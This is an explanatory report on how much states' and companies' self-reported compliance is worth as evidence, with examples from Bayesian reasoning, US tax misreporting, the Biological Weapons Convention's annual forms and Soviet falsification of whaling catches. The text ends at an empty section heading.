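# Self-reported questionnaires and transparency as evidence of compliance with AI commitments

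## What a self-report can and cannot prove

Many treaties, and most of the safety promises made by developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have no inspection body with the right to enter sites, examine records or test systems. Outsiders therefore judge compliance largely from what the parties say about themselves. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange annual forms about their laboratories, and AI developers answer the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire, publish policies and issue incident notices. Self-reporting is inexpensive and lets the parties keep their secrets, which is a good part of why they agree to it, but it is less clear how much anyone learns from the reports.

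Suppose a company promises to test every new AI model, before release, for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A year later, the company posts a page stating that it tested all four models it released. A reader with no other information can't tell whether the company ran all four tests or skipped one and posted the same page anyway. The page is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a company that had skipped a test would have been less likely to post it than one that had run all four, and the reader can't determine from the page how much less likely.

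### Terms, and three kinds of failure

The company's promise is a **commitment**, meaning a promise by a state or company about its conduct. Commitments can be legally binding (a treaty or law) or voluntary (a pledge or code). The page is a **self-report**, meaning any statement about compliance by the party whose compliance is in question. A **declaration** is a self-report that a treaty or law requires a party to file and that others may check. The duty to file changes how an outsider should interpret silence, and the prospect of a check does the same for a report of no violations.

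**Verification** means establishing whether a party complies without relying on its word alone. A page from the company is still the company's word, however long and detailed it is. **Corroboration** is evidence from a source the reporting party does not control, such as a measurement, a trade record, a leak or an outside test, and it may fall well short of verification. If an outside laboratory finds that one of the four models readily gives advice on weapons, the page becomes harder to believe, but the finding does not establish that the company skipped the test. The company may have tested badly, or tested properly and released the model anyway.

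Self-reports fail in three ways. In **non-participation**, the company posts nothing. In **omission**, it posts a page that lacks some of the relevant facts, because it leaves a field blank, writes that it "tests its models thoroughly", or reads the word "release" so narrowly that a model sold only to business customers does not count. In a **false report**, it states something it knows is untrue, such as that it tested four models when it tested three. All three are called under-reporting. A company that reports a test it mistakenly believes it ran has filed an inaccurate report, but not a false one in this sense.

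Some of these failures are easier for an outsider to notice than others. Anyone with a list of the parties can spot non-participation. A careful reader can find a blank field or an evasive answer, but will miss a narrow reading of the question unless they already know what the party left out. A false report looks like a true one, so only corroboration can expose it. But a party that files a false report may later be caught in a lie, while one that omits something can usually claim it misunderstood the question, so a cautious violator will presumably prefer to omit.

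### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose an observer believes, before reading any reports, that 70% of the parties to a commitment comply with it. Suppose also that 95% of compliers file a clean report (the rest file late or muddled ones), and that 90% of violators file one too, because they see little risk in it. Out of 1,000 parties, 665 of the 700 compliers and 270 of the 300 violators would then file clean reports. Compliers would account for 665 of the 935 clean reports, or 71%. A clean report therefore raises the observer's estimate that a party complies by only about one percentage point, because violators file clean reports almost as often as compliers do.

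The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds of compliance after the report = odds before × (share of compliers who file such a report ÷ share of violators who do)

The odds of compliance before the report are 7 to 3, or 2.33. The fraction in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, about 1.06, so the odds afterwards are 2.46, which is again 71%. If violators filed clean reports exactly as often as compliers, the fraction would be 1 and a report of any length would leave the odds unchanged. Even if every complier filed a clean report, and 90% of violators still did, the estimate would reach only 72%.

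Corroboration reduces the share of violators whose clean reports go unchallenged. Suppose that, because of outside tests or trade records, only 30% of violators file a clean report unchallenged. The rest admit the breach, keep quiet, or file a clean report that the evidence contradicts. Now 665 compliers and 90 violators have unchallenged clean reports, and the estimate rises to 88%. The compliers' reports may be worded as before, but they are better evidence because fewer violators have unchallenged clean reports. This assumes that the outside evidence is accurate. If it also cast doubt on honest reports, leaving only 60% of compliers with unchallenged clean reports, the estimate would drop back to 82%.

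When the same party files clean reports year after year, the later ones add almost no evidence to the first. A violator that filed a clean report last year has every reason to file another this year, so the second report was nearly certain once the first had been filed. Ten clean reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the estimated probability of compliance from 70% to about 80% only if they were independent.

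The same reasoning applies to parties that file no report. Suppose that in a laxer scheme, 20% of compliers and 40% of violators stay silent. Of the 1,000 parties, 260 are then silent, 140 of them compliers, and the estimated chance that a silent party complies falls from 70% to about 54%. That is a much larger shift than a clean report produced in the uncorroborated scheme, but the silent party is still more likely than not to comply. Silence is strong evidence of violation only where compliers nearly always file. If only 5% of compliers stayed silent, against the same 40% of violators, the estimate would fall to 23%. Chasing late filers is therefore useful even when their reports reveal little, because each complier that files makes the remaining silence stronger evidence of violation.

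These shares are invented. In practice, the share of violators with clean reports is the hardest to find, because an uncaught violator looks compliant in every record an observer has.

### When a party will admit a breach

The share of violators that file clean reports is not a fixed fact about their character. It depends on what an admission costs them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked this out for ordinary law enforcement. In their model an authority examines people with some probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on anyone whom it finds to have done the harmful act. A person who comes forward pays a different sanction, *r*, and escapes the examination. Violators come forward only when

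*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

that is, when admitting costs no more than the chance of discovery times the cost of discovery. (At exact equality a violator is indifferent, and the model assumes honesty.) For a state or an AI developer the costs need not be fines. They may be lost contracts, a lawsuit, new sanctions or plain embarrassment.

Suppose a party loses 10 if it admits a violation and 50 if it conceals the violation and is discovered. With a 10% chance of discovery, it loses an average of 5 by concealing, so it keeps quiet. With a 30% chance, the average loss rises to 15, so it does better to admit. Admitting is strictly better only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. This assumes the party cares only about average losses; a party that especially fears the large loss would admit at a lower chance of discovery.

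Lawmakers can lower the threshold by making concealment itself an offence. Kaplow and Shavell note that under the US federal law on hazardous waste, a firm that fails to report a release risks fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release, and that American hit-and-run statutes generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. In the example, an extra penalty of 25 for concealment would raise the cost of discovery to 75, and a chance of discovery of a little over 13% would then be enough.

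Now suppose that the authority, or the public, treats an admitted breach as harshly as a discovered one, so that both carry a penalty of 50. The party admits the breach only if *p* × 50 is at least 50, which means discovery must be certain. Harsher punishment doesn't help, because doubling both penalties leaves the condition unchanged. A confessed breach is still a breach, and people who are angry about breaches will direct their anger at the ones they know of. But if they treat a company that confesses as harshly as one that hid its breach, they will hear of fewer breaches, and a clean report will again be very weak evidence of compliance.

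In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, the penalty for a violator who confesses, *r*, exactly equals *p* × *s*, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty for those who are caught. Violators then expect the same penalty whether or not they confess, so the rule deters as many people as before, and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who come forward. If *r* were lower, or if confession were fully forgiven, violators would still confess, but the expected penalty for breaking the rule would fall and the rule would deter fewer people.

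Their scheme also needs examinations to continue, so that anyone who does not confess still faces one with probability *p*. If *p* is zero, a violator will admit a breach only when admitting it carries no penalty, and an admission without a penalty deters nobody. So the model does not support replacing discovery with self-reporting. Where there is no inspection body, something else has to provide *p*.

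Evidence of a breach can come from an employee who talks, a supplier whose records don't match, an instrument that detects a banned substance in the air, a researcher who buys the product and tests it, or a foreign intelligence service. Which of these matters depends on the breach. Outside testing could show that a released model is dangerous, but the employee who should have run the company's own test is best placed to reveal that it was skipped. Weak sources can also combine. If two independent sources each have a 10% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one does so is 19%, just short of the threshold in the example. A third source raises it to 27%, which makes admitting the breach the better choice. Real sources are seldom fully independent (a leak may prompt a journalist to find a tester), and a party bases its decision on the chance of exposure it believes it faces.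 A company that has never seen a competitor exposed may think that chance is close to zero, even if it is higher.

### Silence as bad news

According to a well-known argument, honest parties can make all this much easier by speaking up. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If he writes "at least six apples" on the box, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, so the seller does best to print the true number. Milgrom (1981),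 in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly found that, in equilibrium, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

Applied to commitments, the argument is that a company that ran all its tests gains by publishing them. Readers should infer that a company that publishes nothing, or writes that it tests "at least some" of its models, had nothing better to publish, and mark it down. The prospect of being marked down should lead every company but the worst to report in full. If companies and readers behaved this way, a law against lying would be enough, and there would be little need for one that compels disclosure.

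The argument depends heavily on the ban on lying, however. Grossman assumes that buyers can check every statement afterwards at no cost, as they can count the oranges in a crate or weigh a diamond. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explicitly limits the result to cases where antifraud law is strong enough to keep sellers truthful. So the argument assumes that someone can check the sellers' statements, even though it seems to make inspection unnecessary. The statements must also be precise enough to check. Grossman's example of one that is too vague is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a company's claim that its safety testing is "rigorous" has the same problem.

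Two further assumptions in the model affect how to interpret silence. The first is that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, and buyers know that he knows. If readers think a company may never have measured the thing in question, a company with bad results can stay silent and pass for one with no results. The second is that disclosure carries no risk and takes no effort. In practice, an honest party may stay silent to protect trade secrets, or because it is a small ministry with nobody to fill in the form. Parties like these are the silent 20% of compliers in the calculation above, and because of them silence lowered the estimate only to 54% rather than close to zero.

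Even when the assumptions hold, readers have to draw the inference, and many do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers should have treated silence as a very bad sign, but their actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were not sceptical enough. Senders seem to have anticipated this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

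The lack of scepticism appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. This suggests a problem for annual forms, whose readers get one round a year and seldom learn what a blank field should have contained. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that withholding information will count against those who withhold it. However, people who read such forms for a living, such as arms-control analysts, may well be harder to fool than players in a laboratory game, and the experiment does not measure how far these professionals fall short of adequate scepticism.

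### Misreported income in the United States

Income tax is a rare case where self-reports can be compared with and without corroboration, because tax authorities audit a sample of them. An American employee reports wages on a tax return, and the employer separately sends the same figure to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A sole trader's takings often have no second record. The latest IRS projections, issued in October 2024, cover tax year 2022. According to Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, taxpayers report wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. The net misreporting rate (roughly, the share of the income due on tax returns that does not appear there) is about 55% for income with little or no reporting by third parties, such as some business, farm and rental income. According to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, by the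 Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal policy group, such income accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in individual income tax lost to underreporting.

The second record doesn't explain all of that difference. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so workers have less to gain by understating their pay. The IRS finds that compliance is higher with third-party reporting, and higher still when tax is also withheld. Sole traders also have harder calculations to do, so some of the 55% will be honest error. The difference is still very large after generous allowances for both.

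The same projections divide the total shortfall of $696 billion by type of failure. Johnson attributes $63 billion to people who filed no return, which is non-participation, and $539 billion to tax understated on returns filed on time, which covers omissions, false reports and mistakes. The remaining $94 billion was reported correctly but not paid on time. Someone who counted only the missing returns would have accounted for about a tenth of the tax lost through non-filing and understatement combined.

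How much of the rest is deliberate is disputed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its first estimate of tax fraud in *Tax Fraud* (2026), putting it at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* reports the IRS head's objection that this definition of fraud was too broad and included ordinary noncompliance. If a tax authority that can demand receipts cannot easily tell a lie from a mistake, the reader of a voluntary questionnaire probably cannot either.

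The misreporting figures are also dated. The IRS based them on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted to fit 2022, and has delayed the update due in autumn 2025. The chance of being caught has probably fallen since then. A Treasury watchdog found that the IRS lost almost 10,000 audit and collection staff from fiscal 2024 to January 2026, and that audit revenue fell 35% in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. If the inequality above holds, misreporting should rise most for income that only an audit would reveal, and much less for wages, which employers still report to the IRS.

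## The Biological Weapons Convention's annual forms

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. According to the United Nations (2025), states that join may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. They must destroy any they hold or convert them to peaceful uses, refuse to help anyone else obtain them, and take the measures necessary to prevent these activities in their own countries. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 190 parties after two more joined in 2025, but no inspection body checks whether they comply.

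The convention's lack of inspections dates from the Cold War. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and the United States, which had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, did not think such weapons useful enough to insist on inspections. Checking would also have been hard, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons, and a plant may be able to switch back to vaccines before inspectors arrive. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

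In 1994 the parties set up a group to strengthen the treaty, and it drafted a legally binding protocol that would have required states to file declarations and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. The talks stopped that year, as Richard Guthrie notes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), one of his daily reports from the treaty's meetings. That left a set of annual forms, which diplomats call confidence-building measures (CBMs).

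### What states report each April

The parties agreed on the forms in 1986, at the second of the conferences they hold about every five years to review the treaty. They wanted to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to promote cooperation in peaceful biology. Experts from 39 states met the next spring to design the forms, and the first returns were due in October 1987. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), an official account by the small UN office that serves the treaty, lists the changes since then. In 1991 the parties added questions about biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The last changes came in 2011, when the parties tidied the forms and dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists.

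Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. It consists of a cover sheet and six forms.

| Form | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| Cover sheet (Form 0) | A summary, with the options "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare" for each form |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories that meet very high safety standards or specialise in work directly related to the convention |
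| A, part 2 | National biodefence research and development programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, or similar events caused by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | How the state encourages scientists to publish biological research and use it for permitted purposes |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures |
| F | Past offensive and defensive research and development programmes |
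| G | Vaccine production facilities |

The "nothing to declare" option saves work for a country with no high-containment laboratory. It also replaces a blank, which could mean anything, with a statement. A state that knowingly ticks "nothing to declare" under biodefence while running a biodefence programme has filed a false report rather than just omitted information. But Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told the parties in August 2025 that states answer the questions on the cover sheet in different ways, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript, so the same tick may not mean the same thing in two returns. "Nothing new to declare" refers the reader to an earlier return, so it is only as reliable as that return.

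The parties originally described the forms as "politically binding", and governments still disagree about whether that phrase obliges them to take part or merely encourages them. The forms are not declarations in the sense defined earlier, because neither the treaty nor any other law requires a state to submit them and nobody has a right to check what it writes. Feakes similarly told the delegates that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", and that their designers did not intend them as tools for assessing compliance.

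Each state also decides whether its return is public or restricted. The unit posts public returns on its website, while restricted ones are open only to other parties, who need a password. A few states submit both versions, as Belgium and the United States did in 2023, which at least lets outsiders know that a restricted version exists.

### Who files

No more than half of the parties submitted forms in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. Participation has grown steadily since. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023, the first year with more than a hundred, and 113 for 2024, about 60% of the parties. (Shearer and colleagues count 104 for 2023 because they leave out the second versions that a few states filed.) By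 mid-August 2025 the unit had received 102, 14 more than at the same point in 2024, and Feakes expected the year to end well above the record of 113.

Other figures from his briefing support this. The number of states that met the April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, and the number that had never filed fell from 62 to 35. Nine states filed for the first time in 2025 alone. Since 2022 the unit had run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties, largely with donated money. Feakes attributed the progress to this outreach and to growing interest among governments, and warned that it could reverse if the donations stopped. Nobody knows how many of the new filers would have filed anyway. But a state that begins filing after a training course probably hadn't known how to before, so the fall from 62 to 35 is a reason to doubt that states that don't file are usually hiding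 a violation.

Only 63 states, a third of the membership, filed in each of the six years to 2025. A return does not have to be complete. Japan has promoted a "step-by-step" approach in which a new filer sends the forms it can manage and adds the others in later years. Supporters argue that some data are better than none, which is reasonable, but the approach makes a missing form harder to interpret. A rising count of returns can also hide large differences in how much they contain.

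About 75 parties filed no forms in 2024. Suppose ten states were secretly running weapons programmes and none of them filed. An analyst who treated a missing form as a sign of guilt would still be wrong about some 65 of the 75. The analyst would be wrong even more often if some of the ten had filed, and they would have good reason to, because filing makes a state look cooperative.

### Who reads the returns

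Outsiders can see only a minority of the returns. In 2023, 31 of the 104 that Shearer and colleagues counted were public. In 2025 the public share was slightly higher, at 35% of the returns received by mid-August, or about 36 returns from fewer than a fifth of the parties. University researchers and campaign groups might have the time to compare a return with scientific papers or satellite images, but they can do so only for states that make their returns public.

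Governments can open all the returns, but many of the officials responsible for them seldom look at those from other states. In late 2024 the unit held a workshop in Geneva for national contact points, the officials who prepare their countries' returns. About 90 parties took part, and about 60 participants answered a live poll. When asked whether they looked at other states' returns, 29% answered not at all, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% (about four people) regularly.

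Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. The respondents had attended a workshop on the treaty and chosen to answer, so they were probably keener than other contact points, and the true share of regular readers may be even lower. But the poll could also have missed some readers, because a contact point's main job is to write a return. An intelligence analyst in the same government might study a rival's forms closely without the contact point knowing. Registrations on the unit's online platform are a rougher measure of readership. In August 2025 the platform had more than 440 registered users from 126 parties, so some 60 parties had none.

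The support unit's mandate is to receive the returns, distribute them, help states prepare them and report how many have arrived. It does not check them for errors, and it has no authority to ask why a laboratory listed last year is missing from this year's form. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees noted that, without a formal process for reviewing a return and following up with the state that sent it, a reader who notices a discrepancy can't easily learn whether it reflects deceit or a clerical error.

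Some governments want a modest change to this. A draft considered by the parties in 2025 would have had the unit compile factual information on the returns. Switzerland called the proposal particularly valuable because the unit's existing reports give only the number of submissions. Iran asked where the information would come from and argued that it should not include open sources. That restriction would exclude news reports, scientific papers and commercial satellite images, which are the outside evidence most likely to show that a return is wrong. In the Geneva poll, 77% of those who answered saw value in discussing the returns collectively, so readership may be low partly because there is no occasion on which reading them would be useful.

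### Why states stay silent or leave things out

Shearer and colleagues give the fullest account of why the forms fall short. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The interviewees spoke on condition that the researchers would not attribute remarks to them. The team coded the interviews by theme and identified the topics that came up most often or on which officials and outside experts disagreed. They did not assess whether the interviewees' opinions were correct.

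Many of the reported obstacles come from limited capacity. A country's relevant laboratories may be spread across several ministries, universities and private firms, and the official who fills in the form has to work out which of them count and whom to ask. The first return takes the most effort; later ones usually start from the previous year's text. In small governments, the same few people also write reports on health emergencies and on the UN resolution meant to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. Feakes added that many contact points have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. In his poll, a third of respondents reported spending more than two weeks on the return, and almost half wanted guidance or substantial help with it. In the August 2025 debate, Bhutan's delegation suggested that the main obstacle was a shortage of resources, not of political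 will, and others agreed, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

Other gaps exist because states are unwilling to report. Some governments regard the forms as wholly voluntary and feel free to skip them. Several of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought that, without a legal duty, states share only what they want to. Interviewees also thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. If they are right, the forms are least informative where other sources are also missing. Interviewees were broadly worried that certain states deliberately omit or misrepresent prohibited work.

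Lack of capacity and unwillingness are not always separable. A ministry with two disarmament officials could complete the forms if it gave them priority, but may decline because it thinks nobody will read them. Shearer and colleagues describe a cycle in which poor participation makes the returns less valuable, which discourages participation further. Honest mistakes add to the confusion. States understand "biodefence" differently, translators vary in how they translate key terms, and an understaffed ministry may have nobody to check the draft.

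The evidence about motives comes disproportionately from states that do file. Of the study's 23 delegation interviews, 17 were with regular filers, three with new participants, and only two with states that had filed rarely or never. Eleven states declined to take part. Feakes told the parties that persistent non-filers had given the unit little information about their reasons. Lack of resources may well be the true explanation for most of them, but it is also the most convenient one for an unwilling government to give.

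Even a willing and well-staffed government would leave things out, because the questions are old. They concentrate on laboratories with the highest level of containment, but interviewees pointed out that scientists can do much of the work on dangerous pathogens in less protected laboratories, which the forms may not capture. Floor space and staff numbers were better evidence of a weapons programme when one needed a large plant. Information about publications and outbreaks was hard to find in the 1980s, but now appears online long before a state submits its annual form. Adding questions would close some gaps, but might lead more states to stop submitting the forms.

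Russia wants to add a question about military biological work that states carry out in other countries. It says that states doing such work omit it from their returns, and calls this a serious deficiency. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation, especially in poorer countries. One was interested in the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive. The dispute illustrates a general difficulty with fixed questionnaires, which is that the parties being questioned also write the questions.

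### Weapons programmes and the forms

At least one country, the Soviet Union, filed the forms while violating the convention. After joining, it expanded its biological weapons work into an enormous secret programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme was still running during the first few years of the exchange, which began in 1987. Russia told the parties in August 2025 that it had taken part every year since then and had volunteered more than the forms require. In those early years the forms included no question about offensive programmes, so a government could describe a laboratory's legitimate work and leave out the rest.

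Other governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. The British and American governments then confronted the Soviet government in private, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States that year and gave much more detail.

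An earlier warning came in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed dozens in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Such an outbreak would belong on Form B today, but a government that lied about the cause in 1979 could have repeated the lie on the form.

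In 1992 Russia used Form F, the new form on past programmes, to acknowledge an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March of that year. It was admitting to about 17 years of violation, which is remarkable for a self-report. But defectors had already told the main interested governments about the programme, so Russia had little left to protect by denying it, much as the incentive inequality in the previous section would predict. The US government judged the form incomplete and in some respects misleading. In later compliance reports, it complained that Russia's returns had never satisfactorily documented whether the old weapons material had been destroyed or converted to peaceful use. Since 2021 it has asserted in those reports that Russia has an active offensive programme. Russia denies this, and because the American evidence is largely secret, outsiders have to decide which government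 to believe without seeing most of it.

Iraq's case differs because it had signed but not ratified the convention while it was building its weapons, and the annual forms played no part. It ratified in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council also required it to accept UN inspectors. Iraq first told them it had no biological weapons. The inspectors then traced imports of tens of tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, and this was far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. Iraq had no good explanation, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. It admitted loading them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected in August. Even with inspectors in the country, disproving Iraq's false reports took more than four years and required trade records and a defector.

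South Africa was a party to the convention throughout the 1980s, when its apartheid government ran Project Coast, a secret programme that developed poisons and germs for assassination and other uses. American and British diplomats challenged the South African government about it in 1994. The public learned the details after 1997, when police arrested Project Coast's head, Wouter Basson, on drug charges and recovered trunks of the programme's papers. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on it the following year.

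Leaving something off a form does not prove a violation, however. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. The United States had filed its forms regularly but had not reported these projects under biodefence. Officials maintained that the work was defensive and therefore lawful, while critics thought that building a bomblet, at least, came close to what the treaty forbids. A foreign analyst comparing the forms with the newspaper's account would have found the same omissions whether or not the projects were lawful.

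Insiders, import records, a police search and journalists revealed these programmes, and none of them depended on a close reading of anyone's form. The forms became useful once other evidence existed, because they gave other states written claims to test, something they lack when a state files nothing. American and British officials, for example, could compare Moscow's account in Form F, claim by claim, with what the defectors had told them.

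### What the forms do well

The forms are poor evidence of compliance. Their defenders reply that they should not be judged by that standard, and the support unit says they were not designed for that purpose. According to CBW Events' summary of the 2025 debate, delegates held that the forms can promote compliance but cannot be used to assess it.

One argument for the forms is that they help governments meet their treaty duty to prevent biological weapons work at home. To complete the forms, a government has to find out which high-containment laboratories it has, who runs them and which laws apply to them. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that doing this every year helped them understand their own biosecurity systems and research, build relationships with the people responsible, and find gaps in their laws. CBW Events adds that it brings together ministries that do not routinely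 talk to each other about the treaty. A government that discovers an unregulated laboratory in this way is better placed to comply, even if no other country reads its forms. The argument is plausible, particularly for countries with young biotechnology sectors, but the evidence comes from interviews with officials who work on the forms, and the study did not measure whether oversight improved.

The forms may also help honest states avoid suspicion. A new high-containment laboratory next to an army base will look alarming in a satellite image. If the state has already described the laboratory and its purpose, foreign analysts have an innocent explanation to compare with what else they know. A state with a weapons programme could give the same explanation, so it proves nothing by itself, but analysts can check whether the laboratory has the staff, publications and equipment that fit its stated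 purpose. This helps a country that has nothing to hide and receives few foreign visitors, and it takes only modest effort.

The defenders' other main argument is that participation is rising, which Ireland and the United States both welcomed in the 2025 debate. More returns mean more laboratories on record and more officials who understand the treaty. If participation rose well beyond 60%, a state's failure to file would also be more informative. But higher participation has little bearing on whether the returns are accurate, since the Soviet Union filed every year while running a secret biological weapons programme.

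Several governments think the forms could be developed into something stronger. Panama suggested that they could contribute to a future verification system, for instance as declarations or as pointers for on-site inspections, and Switzerland proposed considering whether to make some of them legally binding. Other delegations would rather develop verification measures than improve the forms. Iran and Russia told the meeting that the forms were no substitute for a binding verification agreement. They are right, but because such an agreement has been unattainable since 2001, the argument also gives a government that dislikes scrutiny a respectable reason to leave the forms as they are.

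### What the Working Group agreed in 2026

The parties returned to these questions in a Working Group on strengthening the convention, which their 2022 review conference created and which began work in 2023. One of its seven topics is confidence-building, and another is compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal, and the political climate has made consensus difficult. In December 2025 the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025), the treaty's annual gathering, could not adopt its programme of work.

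The Working Group started with fairly modest ideas for the forms. The draft text its chair circulated before the August 2025 session would have created a training programme led by the support unit, endorsed step-by-step filing, improved the electronic platform, and included help with the forms in international aid projects. It would also have started a process for reviewing the forms. Ireland noted the suggestion of a review every five years and wanted to allow an earlier one if needed, while Iran saw no need for a new channel to update the forms.

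The disagreement over changes lasted into the group's ninth session, in August 2026. Russia pressed for the text to say that the parties would consider existing proposals, including its own on military laboratories abroad. Other states wanted the text to include voluntary transparency measures. These are exercises outside the forms, such as peer review, in which a state invites others to examine how it carries out the treaty. Supporters see these exercises as a way to test ideas for verification, while opponents think they distract from it.

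Peru, which led the small group on the subject, drafted a compromise that tried to balance the two sets of proposals. On 21 August, the last day of the session, Iran and the United States asked for more time to study it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Australia also asked for time, because its small delegation had not been able to attend every group, but then withdrew its reservation, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. The chair declared the paragraph agreed, and with it the whole section on confidence-building.

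That agreement is provisional. No state has to stand by the parts of the report it accepted in August unless the group later accepts the whole. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and states still disagree over trade sanctions, funding and the role of consensus. Any report then goes to the review conference in 2027. The chair warned in August that if the conference only starts new processes, some decisions might have to wait until the next one, in 2032. The returns due in April 2027 will almost certainly use the forms as last revised in 2011.

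## Whale catches and CFC-11: reports later checked against independent records

The overall accuracy of the biological weapons returns is unknown because no outsider has a complete record to compare them with. Researchers eventually obtained such a record for two environmental treaties. Soviet scientists had kept true logs from their country's whaling fleets, and laboratories had been measuring atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, for decades. Both sets of official figures turned out to be badly wrong. The Soviet government knew its whaling returns were false, whereas the Chinese government may well have believed much of what it said about CFC-11.

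### Reported and true whale catches

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), made up of the member governments, limited the total catch, set seasons, closed some waters and banned the killing of calves, nursing females, undersized animals and, at various times, whole species. The treaty's rules required whalers to declare the number, species, sex, length and location of their catches to a central register, the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. Until 1972, no international observers sailed with the fleets to check these declarations. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, members had no way to report violations other than their own.

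The Soviet Union began falsifying its catch reports in 1948. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how. The fleets killed protected species and left them out of the reports. They altered the recorded details of undersized animals and nursing females so that the catches looked legal. They also reported killing more whales of permitted species than they had, which made the totals believable. Ivashchenko and Clapham's figures for some of the main catches follow.

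| Soviet catch | Reported | True | Reported as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic, all species (1946–86) | 185,778 | 338,336 | 55% |
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 | 6% |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 | 0.1% |
| Antarctic fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 | 118% |
| North Pacific, all species (1948–79) | 169,615 | 194,177 | 87% |

Worldwide, the Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and failed to report about 179,000 of them, or a third. This figure understates the falsification because the Soviet Union also reported whales that its fleets had not killed, which offset some of the unreported catch. In the Antarctic, it under-reported some species by a combined 160,700 whales or so, about 8,000 more than the difference between the total actual and reported catches. For the North Pacific, where the two totals are fairly close, *Soviet catches of whales in the North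 Pacific* found false figures for eight of the 12 species hunted.

The humpback catches had the worst effects. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close for lack of whales. In the North Pacific, the Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported most of them as males. Misled by these returns, the IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which the fleets had already severely depleted.

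### Why the fleets falsified their returns

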